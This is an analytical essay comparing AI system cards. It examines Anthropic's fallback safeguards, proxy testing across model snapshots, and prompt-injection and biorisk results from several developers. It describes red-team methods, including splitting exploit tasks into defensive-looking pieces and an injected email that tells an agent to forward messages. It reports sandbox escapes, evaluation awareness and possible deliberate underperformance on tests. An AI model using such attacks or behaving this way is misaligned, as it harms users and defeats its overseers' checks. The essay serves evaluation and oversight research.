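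Fable 5.1 has no scores because its classifiers "consistently" hand these tests to Opus 4.8. From this Anthropic infers that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. The classifiers do seem thorough, since they flagged essentially all the examples of harmful cyber activity in a separate coverage test. The inference is reasonable for the tests in the chapter, but Anthropic gives no percentage for "consistently" and could have confirmed the inference by running Fable 5.1 on even one of the tests.

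The conclusion is too broad if it is applied to all cyber tasks. All four capability tests in the chapter involve building exploits, which the classifiers are meant to stop. But Anthropic chose to let every Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities, reasoning that this mostly helps defenders. When the classifiers allow such a request, Fable 5.1 answers it, so Opus 4.8's scores can't be used to judge the quality of the answer. Attackers also start by searching for vulnerabilities, so the tests leave a gap in the evidence about misuse as well as usefulness.

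The inference also depends on attackers sending requests that look like the tests. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers split a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. That may be right, but the card doesn't report testing the weaker model on the same tasks without Fable 5.1's contributions.

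The interface also matters. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) explained that its web, desktop and mobile apps switch automatically to an Opus model and notify the user. The main API blocked the request and returned a reason by default, but developers could add fallback. A single cyber score for Fable 5 would therefore have needed a note on the interface.

The September card's summary obscures the difference between the two products by describing both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic has released. The test results support this claim for Mythos 5.1, but for Fable 5.1 it can only refer to the underlying weights, because the product performs at the same level as an older model, according to the cyber chapter.

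Comparisons with other developers need still more care. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, and Anthropic's caution about comparing its results with public leaderboards applies to this figure. Refusals or filters could lower a competitor's score even if its model is just as skilled. A developer could also score higher by using a harness built for its own model instead of the standard one. Readers can't correct for either effect without knowing how each score was produced.

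### What fallback does to behaviour

Anthropic made a similar inference about behaviour in its launch post for the June models, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. It reasoned that Fable 5's level of alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model was the same. Alignment here means, roughly, that a model neither misbehaves on its own initiative nor cooperates with misuse. The reasoning holds for the shared weights but overlooks that, with fallback, a different model answers some of Fable's requests.

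In Section 6.4.9 of the September card, Anthropic tested this with a version of its automated behavioural audit, in which one model plays out scenarios with the model under study and another judges the results. The full audit has about 4,100 investigations per model and lets the tested model use real tools in some of them. The fallback comparison used about 720 scenarios, all conducted as conversations with simulated tools. Fable 5.1 ran with all its classifiers and with fallback to Opus 4.8 for cyber requests and Opus 5 for requests about biology or AI research. Mythos 5.1 ran with every classifier except the cyber ones, and flagged conversations were cut off instead of passing to another model.

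Fable 5.1 came out slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1. The fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A safeguard that reduces the skill available to an attacker can thus increase the number of harmful requests that get an answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that Mythos 5.1 would refuse 95 of 100 flagged requests and the fallback model would refuse 90. The product would answer 10 with fallback, 5 if the classifiers only monitored requests, and none if they blocked every flagged request.

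Anthropic plays down the decline, and its argument has some merit. It says the fallback models are less capable, so their help is less useful to an attacker. It adds that, at scores this low, the audit mostly measures willingness to give slight help. But the point about capability is strongest for requests where the danger depends on the model's skill, such as building an exploit. It is weaker for a request that any recent model could fulfil, such as writing a threatening message, if a classifier happened to flag it.

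The comparison can't show exactly how much of the difference comes from fallback, because the two set-ups also differed in their cyber classifiers. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Fable 5.1 for helping with prohibited cyberattacks, which Anthropic attributes to the missing classifiers. A cleaner experiment would keep all the classifiers on and change only what happens after a flag. Even so, the comparison is one of the more useful parts of the card because it measures something closer to the delivered product than the main audit does.

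A result reported for Fable 5.1 can also come mostly from the fallback model. In one of the card's prompt-injection tests, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests that received a valid response, so a reader could easily mistake the result for a measurement of Fable 5.1.

### The gap on Terminal-Bench

For most ordinary capabilities, the card gives a single score for both products. The exception is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks carried out through a computer's command line. Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, even though the two products have the same weights.

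The 5.1-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 is only just statistically significant, assuming each attempt counts as independent. Mythos 5.1 made 10 attempts at each task, for a total of 660, and Fable 5.1 made 15, for a total of 990. Under that assumption, the standard errors are √(0.609 × 0.391 / 660), or 1.9 points, for Mythos 5.1 and √(0.558 × 0.442 / 990), or 1.6 points, for Fable 5.1. Both agree with the range of 1.6 to 2 points that Anthropic gives for all models. The standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 1.6²), or about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.2 to 10 points.

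So the gap is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Both products attempted the same 66 tasks, so comparing them task by task would probably narrow the range. The previous generation's results, 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5, offer some support for a real gap.

Anthropic doesn't explain the gap when it discusses the result, but the likely cause is fallback. The benchmark includes computational biology, and its other technical tasks might also trigger a classifier. The gap of 5.1 points equals about 3.4 of the 66 tasks, so it could appear if weaker models handled just a few of them. Anthropic could easily publish the share of attempts that fell back, which would show whether this explanation is right. That figure would also help readers interpret the other benchmarks, where Anthropic reports a single score for both products and readers can't tell whether fallback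 made no difference or only one product was tested.

### A safeguard that users could not see

All the fallback described so far is visible, at least in principle. In the first version of the June 2026 card, dated 9 June, Anthropic also announced a safeguard that would "not be visible to the user", unlike those for cyber and biology. It would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building systems for training them.

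Two days later Anthropic revised the card to say that the safeguard would trigger fallback to an Opus model, as the others did. In the changelog, Anthropic states that it changed the safeguard's behaviour as well as its description, but gives no reason. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version of the safeguard. It kept the discussion of how that version related to the model's welfare, with a note that the discussion refers to the earlier version.

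The original motive was a concern that Claude could help other developers build equally risky systems faster, without equal protections. A hidden limit might have been harder for them to work around, since users who see a block know to try different wording. But it would also have undermined outside testing. An evaluator who gave Fable 5 a machine-learning task and got a poor answer could not have known whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguard had held it back. A customer whose benign project was limited by mistake would also have had no sign that anything was wrong. With visible fallback, testers can at least count the affected requests and set them aside.

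The episode is also a reason to note the date of a card. Someone who read the June card on 9 June would have found a different description of the same product two days later.

### The card for version 5.2

By 11 November 2026 Anthropic had released another pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reviews the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He describes the pair as one underlying model, with more permissive safeguards for Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. He writes "Mythos" by default and mentions Fable only where the difference matters. This shorthand is sensible for a reviewer, but it relies on him to spot the differences.

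In September, Section 6.4.9 compared fallback and blocking. It now covers the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries from which programmers download shared code. Anthropic may have moved the comparison, so the new heading alone doesn't show that it stopped measuring the effects of fallback. The card now also has a separate section on impossible tasks, which a model can't complete without breaking its restrictions. In September, Anthropic listed these among the blind spots of its audit, with some coverage but not enough.

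The exercise in which teams use the model on a hard biological problem had also grown. In September there was one task, which seven of nine participants judged impossible without the model. According to Mowshowitz, the later card has two scenarios with 16 participants each. In the first, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and in the second, 14 did. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. These are all judgements about what would have happened without the model, and no comparison group is mentioned. The teams also had serious practical problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular product interfaces and tools, not necessarily to the model's ability. They might have achieved more with better tools around the same weights.

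## Results from one version used for another: o1, the GPT "pro" models and Mythos 5.2

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, so a result for one is direct evidence about the other. The evidence is weaker when a developer tests one snapshot and releases another. Training often continues during testing, and the developer must then either repeat the tests or use the old results as a proxy. Developers face the same choice when they sell the same weights with a more powerful setting.

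### The o1 card of December 2024

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, three months after o1-preview. In its system card, o1 often scored below o1-preview. The analyst Dylan Patel took the scores at face value and wrote that o1 was worse in many ways. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the version it released. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and complains that he had finished a draft review before he learned this.

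The affected results included the Preparedness evaluations, which OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. Roon said these came from an earlier snapshot that followed instructions less well. In the card, OpenAI rated o1 low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the card contained no warning that the evidence came from a weaker model.

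Roon was not sure why OpenAI had failed to explain this better. Another user asked why the company did not test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that progress was so fast that OpenAI now had to write more cards, and added that the Preparedness evaluations were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to showcase their capabilities.

But a weaker snapshot is least suitable for certifying that a model is not dangerous, because a low score from it does not set an upper limit on what the released model can do. OpenAI's card already described the Preparedness results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might draw out more capability. Testing a weaker snapshot lowers the results further, so both errors make the model look safer than it is.

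Other parts of the card also contained some evidence of underperformance. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves, found that o1 did about as well as people who had two hours per task. It also judged that around 70% of the observed failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. Mowshowitz assumed from the model's performance that METR had the final o1.

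Mowshowitz's criticism goes beyond the evidence when he treats the refusal and jailbreak results as coming from the earlier snapshot too. These include a decline on StrongReject, a benchmark of known jailbreaks. Roon's replies concerned the capability tests, and if OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the released version, the decline was real. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model. Two days later he had no substantive answer, so he could not tell whether the model was worse or the measurement was out of date.

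### The "pro" setting

He also objected that the card did not cover o1 pro, a more powerful version of o1. OpenAI has since sold "pro" versions of several models. As outsiders understand it, a pro version uses the same weights as the ordinary model, with software that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and selects the best. For o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same.

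In the 2025 GPT-5 card, OpenAI called its safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which uses more parallel computation, so it did not rerun most of the tests in the pro setting. It did test the pro setting on biology, because gpt-5-thinking was already near OpenAI's "High" threshold there and parallel computation can raise some scores.

A made-up example shows how much the setting could matter. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time, and the pro software collects eight independent answers. If the software always selects a correct answer when there is one, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%. If it picks at random, the rate stays at 20%. The real gain depends on how many answers the software collects and how well it chooses among them.

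Generating several answers in parallel and selecting one could make a harmful answer more or less likely, depending on how the software selects. If the model has a 1% chance of assisting with a given harmful request on each attempt, at least one of eight answers will assist about 7.7% of the time (1 − 0.99^8). Software that favours the most detailed answer might choose the harmful one, while software that favours the safest would almost always avoid it. If all the failures come from a few requests that the model assists with every time, parallel attempts change nothing. An outsider would need to know more about the selection software to judge whether results from the ordinary setting are a strong proxy for results with parallel attempts.

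In 2026 critics complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing separate safety tests for it. A defender replied that it probably had the same weights as GPT-5.4 Thinking, and suggested that OpenAI might have reasoned that its safety tests should already establish that the underlying model is safe to release even if someone puts malicious software around it, so OpenAI's own software can't make it unsafe. The critics conceded that they should have called GPT-5.4 Pro the most advanced system rather than the most advanced model. They kept their recommendations because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro was close enough to a threshold to need separate tests, or whether OpenAI had run such tests internally.

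The defender's argument is sound only if OpenAI tested the underlying model with software at least as effective as its own. Asking each question once would not meet that condition, but letting the model try many times and keeping the best answer might. Outsiders can approximate the pro setting by querying the ordinary model repeatedly and asking a model to choose the best response. The approximation is imperfect because OpenAI's API does not expose the full reasoning. An attacker could use this method too, which supports OpenAI's focus on the underlying model but also means that its tests should include the method.

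So the critics had shown that published results were missing, but not that OpenAI did no testing. When o3-pro came out without a card, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment was not worth the effort, it should just say so. He also pointed out that the term "system card" implies that more than the model matters.

A statement about which model snapshot a developer tested does not establish which settings it tested. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared developers' biological and chemical safety tests. It recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had run the final rounds on the released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but recorded no such statement for Google DeepMind or Meta. OpenAI could test the released GPT-5 weights and still infer most of the results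 for the pro setting.

### When a proxy is good enough

A developer can defend using one version's results for another by showing that the difference between them cannot raise the risk in question. This may be true for one measure of risk but not another. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the mode changes only the speed, the share of harmful requests that the models help with should stay the same. But an attacker with ten hours could make more attempts, so a test with a fixed time limit might give a worse result.

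Where an increase is possible, the developer can measure it on a representative sample of the tests. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 60 and the ordinary setting scores 40. If the pro setting adds about 5 points on the sample, the developer can reasonably skip the remaining tests, since even double that gain would leave the score well below 60. If the ordinary setting scores 56, the same gain would cross the threshold, and the developer should run the full set. OpenAI's exception for biology followed this logic. The exception mattered less because, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry anyway.

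Samples are less useful for rare failures. If an old snapshot assisted with 1% of harmful requests and the new one assists with 3 of 300, the observed rates match, but the 95% interval for the new rate is about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the true rate could have nearly tripled. Running both snapshots on the same requests helps, as does choosing requests that the old one only just refused.

The o1 episode failed on both grounds, at least in public. The released model followed instructions better, which could plausibly raise its scores on dangerous tasks, and Roon did not say how much it had improved on even a sample of the Preparedness evaluations. The general assurance that the released model was better made the low risk ratings harder to rely on.

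### OpenAI's addenda of 2026

By late 2026 OpenAI was publishing some updates as addenda to existing cards. Its *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, although the name and version number differ. A 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna is an addendum to Luna's own card. GPT-Rosalind-6 also has an addendum, while GPT-6 Cyber has a full card.

Addenda save repetition when little has changed, but they split the evidence about one product between two documents. A reader looking for Terra's rate of harmful answers needs to know whether OpenAI measured it on Terra or carried it over from Astra, and the label "addendum" doesn't show which. Even a full card, such as o1's, doesn't guarantee that the results came from the version it describes. The clearest remedy would be to mark every figure as new or carried over and to give the snapshot, setting and safeguards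 used to measure it. A figure for GPT-6 Luna also needs a date, as one for Fable 5 did in June.

Judging by its name, GPT-6 Cyber may have looser restrictions on security work. If so, results from testing a general GPT-6 product with safeguards on would not apply to it, just as Fable's safeguards-on results do not apply to Mythos.

### A weaker proxy: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how a weaker snapshot can distort a comparison between developers. Selected organisations received this earlier model in April 2026 for cybersecurity work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined cyber test results into an index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Yet some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was not notably better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI suggests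 that part of the confusion arose because there were two versions, an early internal snapshot and the much stronger one that the selected organisations received in April.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large difference between snapshots. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's May results for a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview. The model completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give a very imprecise rate, and the 95% interval for Cooling Tower runs from about 7% to 65%. Still, a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the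 difference if earlier snapshots also had ten attempts.

METR's estimate for Mythos Preview comes from an early version too. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested it during a limited period in March 2026. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The April version may well have managed longer tasks. Any comparison with another developer's released model needs to account for that possibility and for the wide interval.

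### A stronger proxy: METR's test before Mythos 5.2

For Mythos 5.2, by contrast, METR tested an early version, called "Model 3", that was better at AI research and development than the version Anthropic released, according to Mowshowitz. The same codename appears in METR's separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Model 3 finished training in August or September, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

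If an early version is at least as capable as the released version on a test, its score gives an upper bound for the released version. If the danger threshold is 60 and the early version scores 50, the released version must also be below 60, and Anthropic would not need to repeat the test. If the early version scored 65, the released version could be above or below the threshold, so the result would not show that the released version is dangerous.

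The bound applies only to the ability on which the early version was stronger. Being better at AI research does not make it better at biology or at breaking into computers. The testers must also elicit the early version's full ability, since a poor harness could push its score below what the released model achieves with a good one. Someone also has to measure which version is stronger, and if only the developer has done so, outsiders have to trust the developer on the most important premise.

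Checking such a premise from outside can be difficult. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement in place of the redacted evidence.

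An upper bound also reassures only people who agree that it lies below the threshold. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered "Autonomy Threat Model 2", one of the risk categories in its safety policy. He points to METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. He disputes where the threshold should be, so knowing that the released model is somewhat weaker than Model 3 would not resolve the disagreement.

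### Why behaviour does not carry over

The upper-bound argument assumes that a more capable model can do at least as much as a less capable one. No similar assumption holds for what models tend to do. METR separates the two in its own work. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR had API access for ten business days and used five tasks to study the model's possible effect on AI research. METR (2026) states in its summary that it did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

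Anthropic's sandbox-escape tests show how badly a behavioural upper bound can fail. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

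The rate of unsafe behaviour thus fell as the models became more capable. Someone who used Mythos 5.2 as a "stronger" stand-in for Mythos 5.1 would have put the upper limit of Mythos 5.1's rate at 3.1%, when the actual rate was 21%. But newer versions do not always behave better. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on single harmful requests through the API. Further training can change a model's behaviour while barely changing its capabilities, so even snapshots that differ only slightly may behave differently.

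Versions also differ in how often they appear to treat a situation as a test. Anthropic had a judge model score, on a ten-point scale, internal evidence that a model did this and that it affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that scores were in the upper half of the scale in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour.

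That increase alone probably can't account for the fall in sandbox escapes. In the extreme case where the same percentages apply in the sandbox tests and a model that notices the test never escapes, Mythos 5.1 would have escaped in 21 / 65, or about 32%, of the scenarios where it did not notice. If Mythos 5.2 behaved the same way when unaware, it would escape in 32% of the 57% of scenarios where it did not notice. That is about 18% of all scenarios, far above the observed 3.1%. The percentages come from the behavioural audit, so the calculation would change if awareness was much more common in the sandbox.

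Protections also change between versions. Help Net Security reports that in early testing across three of Anthropic's products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms, as Anthropic intends, or more missed attacks. Distinguishing between the two would require running the same attacks against both versions, not just counting blocks.

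## Five developers' cards laid side by side: prompt injection and biological risk

Someone choosing between models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI has to compare tests as well as configurations, because each company decides what to test and how to score it. Prompt injection offers the best chance of a comparison, since Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on nearly the same outside benchmark. Most of the published evidence on biological risk comes from tests that only one company runs.

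In a typical prompt injection, an email contains hidden instructions for an AI agent to forward the last month of messages. The attack succeeds if the agent follows them while summarising the user's inbox. Anthropic points out that the attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

### The prompt-injection results

The outside benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that holds public competitions in attacking AI agents. To make it, Gray Swan removed duplicates from the attacks people submitted and kept those that worked across many models. The firm also makes Shade, an automated attacker that Anthropic uses for some of its other tests. The table compares Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, and with one result for a Google model. "Probes" are Anthropic's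 detectors for injected instructions. They inspect material before the model acts on it.

| Model and test | Test set | Product surface | Safeguards | Reasoning | Does the attacker adapt? | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 attacks, 37 scenarios | Coding, tool use, computer use | Classifiers and fallback on, probes off | On | No | 15 | 1.0% |
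| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 attacks | Coding, tool use, computer use | On, but not itemised | Not given | No | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | As for Fable 5.1 | Coding, tool use, computer use | Whatever the public service includes | On | No | 15 | 9.2% |
| Fable 5.1, earlier Shade attacker | 40 scenarios | Coding | Classifiers and fallback on | On | Trained on these scenarios against older Claude models, then fixed | 200 per scenario | Probes off: 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios. Probes on: 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
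| Fable 5.1, stronger Shade attacker | The same 40 scenarios | Coding | Classifiers and fallback on | On | Trained for longer on these scenarios | 200 per scenario | Probes off: 56.87%, 38 scenarios. Probes on: 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, Shade | 14 scenarios | Computer use | Classifiers and fallback on | On | Trained on these scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07%, 2 scenarios, with probes off or on |
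| Fable 5.1, Anthropic's browser test | 110 scenarios | Claude Cowork, an agent product | Classifiers and fallback on | On, high effort | No, attacks made against Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | Probes off: 2.64%, 10 scenarios. Probes and action blocking on: none |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's GPT-Red test | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Not given | Not given | Not given | Automated attacker, adaptation not described | Averaged per query | 0.21% |

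Google is in the table only because Anthropic reported a figure for a Google model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes layers of defence, including training Gemini 2.5 on attacks, detectors for malicious instructions and safeguards in the surrounding system. A description of defences can't be compared with a success rate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page says the company publishes its full frontier safety results in separate reports and summarises them in its model cards. One such report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers an exploratory approach to misalignment and four areas of severe risk, which don't include prompt injection.

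The table does not rank Meta's Muse Spark or xAI's Grok. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups its behaviour tests under malicious use and loss of control, and assesses dangerous capabilities separately. Grok 4.20 can run in two modes, one of which uses a single agent, so any figure for it would also need to specify the mode.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, the chance is about 14% over 15 attempts and 63% over 100. Two developers with equally vulnerable products could therefore publish accurate figures of 1% and 63%.

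This explains part of the difference between OpenAI's two results for Astra. OpenAI reports 99.79% robustness on its own test, averaged over queries, so 0.21% of attacks succeed. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be 3.1%, compared with the 8.5% that Gray Swan measured. The remaining gap presumably comes from differences between the attacks. GPT-Red is an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra was trained on attacks of this sort. For its tests of known jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't mention a similar precaution for its internal injection test.

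However, the formula can't reliably convert one developer's figure into another's, because real attempts are not independent and some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The error can be large. In Anthropic's tests, the earlier Shade attacker succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would have succeeded at least once in about 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%). Shade succeeded in only 7, because its successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios.

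Developers can avoid the problem by publishing results for different numbers of attempts, as Anthropic does for the Gray Swan benchmark. Fable 5.1's attack success rate rose from 0.1% at one attempt to 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at fifteen.

### Which figures can be compared

Only the three Gray Swan results in the table can be meaningfully compared across developers. The OpenAI and Anthropic cards both use attacks from competitions in the first half of 2026, cover the same three kinds of task and allow 15 attempts. OpenAI also reports 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is within the range of 24% to 53% that Anthropic reports for most rival models. This is at least consistent with the two companies running nearly the same test.

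On this evidence, Fable 5.1 as tested was more robust than Astra as tested. Six extra attacks could not explain the difference between 1.0% and 8.5% unless they were extraordinarily effective. But the difference may not mean that Anthropic's model is better at ignoring injected instructions, because the safeguards differed. Gray Swan tested Claude with its standard classifiers and fallback but without the injection probes. It tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra, and OpenAI doesn't list what was enabled. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through public services that "may or may not include additional safeguards".

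The gap could also come from a few scenarios. If OpenAI's version has the same 37 scenarios with equal weight, an attacker who always succeeded in about three and never in the rest would average 8.5%. Astra's 8.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% are too close to rank, given the uncertainty about safeguards.

The averages also combine results that differ between types of product. Over 15 attempts, attackers' success rates against Fable 5.1 were 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. A company that wants a coding agent needs the coding result, but OpenAI's text gives only the average for Astra. Gray Swan did not test the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 on computer use, so Qwen's average leaves out the category where Fable 5.1 was weakest.

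The choice of models also affects the comparison. People in the competitions tailor their attacks to the target models, and those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic therefore leaves out models that were competition targets, which makes the comparison fairer but removes some older Claude models. OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-5.6 Sol was a target. If it was, the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% overstates how much Astra improved.

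The Shade and browser results can be compared only with those for other Claude models, and even then, how the models rank depends on the attacker. With reasoning on and probes off, the earlier attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. Sonnet 5 did best against both attackers. Turning its reasoning off lowered the earlier attacker's success rate from 0.3% to 0.15% but raised the stronger attacker's from 19.47% to 40.30%.

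Developers can also get a setting wrong without noticing. Gray Swan found that earlier runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning, which is on by default in newer Claude models. Anthropic corrected the results in the September card. Anyone who used the earlier cards to study the effect of reasoning was comparing two sets of runs with reasoning on.

### Whether the successful attacks ran on the fallback model

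Anthropic attributes Fable 5.1's poor coding-test results almost entirely to the fallback to Opus 4.8. The card's figures support this explanation for the two coding tests but not for the other three tests. The table below gives the results without probes.

| Test | Share that fell back | Successes after fallback | Successes against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 1 | 4 |
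| Coding, earlier attacker | 95% | All | 0 of 369 requests |
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% | All | 0 of 2,826 requests |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser | 16% | 21 | 8 |

In the browser test, 11% of the 1,100 attempts, or about 121, fell back to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 20 of these, or about 17%, compared with 0.9% of sessions without fallback. In the stronger coding test, the overall rate of 56.87% implies that attacks succeeded on roughly 89% of the requests Opus 4.8 served. Fallback can make a product harder to misuse for hacking while leaving its users more exposed to injection. Anthropic acknowledges that it needs to improve how its classifiers interact.

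Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the attacks that reached Opus 4.8. The classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and it presumably let through those that looked least like hacking, which may also have been the weakest attacks. Running the same attacks with the cyber classifier off would separate the model's robustness from the effect of the classifier's selection. Outside evaluators can't currently run that test because Anthropic now requires them to keep its blocking classifiers on as a security precaution.

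It is unclear how often users would encounter this problem. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, whereas 99% of that model's requests in the earlier coding test went to Opus 4.8. The low average is only partly reassuring, because an attacker writes the hidden text and might deliberately include something that triggers the classifier. The figures for Fable 5.1 may also not apply to Fable 5.2, whose classifiers block fewer requests and so should send fewer to the fallback models.

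Protections against injection itself also make a large difference. Probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browser test, the probes combined with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions stopped every attack. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so the 2.64% measured without them doesn't apply to any version customers can use. But the browser test used fixed attacks from tests against Opus 4.7, so stopping them all is only weak evidence that the protections would stop an attacker who designs attacks to get past the probes.

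### Biological risk: similar labels, different evidence

For biological risk, developers publish overall ratings that look comparable. Anthropic treats its September 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's top rating is "Critical".

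The two models' risk levels are hard to compare because each company sets its own thresholds and decides which evidence counts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower on the tests for the High level but made slight progress on those for Critical. Zvi Mowshowitz worries that the model may have deliberately underperformed, though he presents this as a general concern about such tests. In Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold but wants to know what score would have changed Anthropic's decision. Without knowing that score, an outsider can't tell whether the model was close to the threshold.

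Comparing the tests behind the ratings requires more detail than developers have usually given. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests. Two of the researchers independently assessed most of the benchmarks, all three then settled any disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

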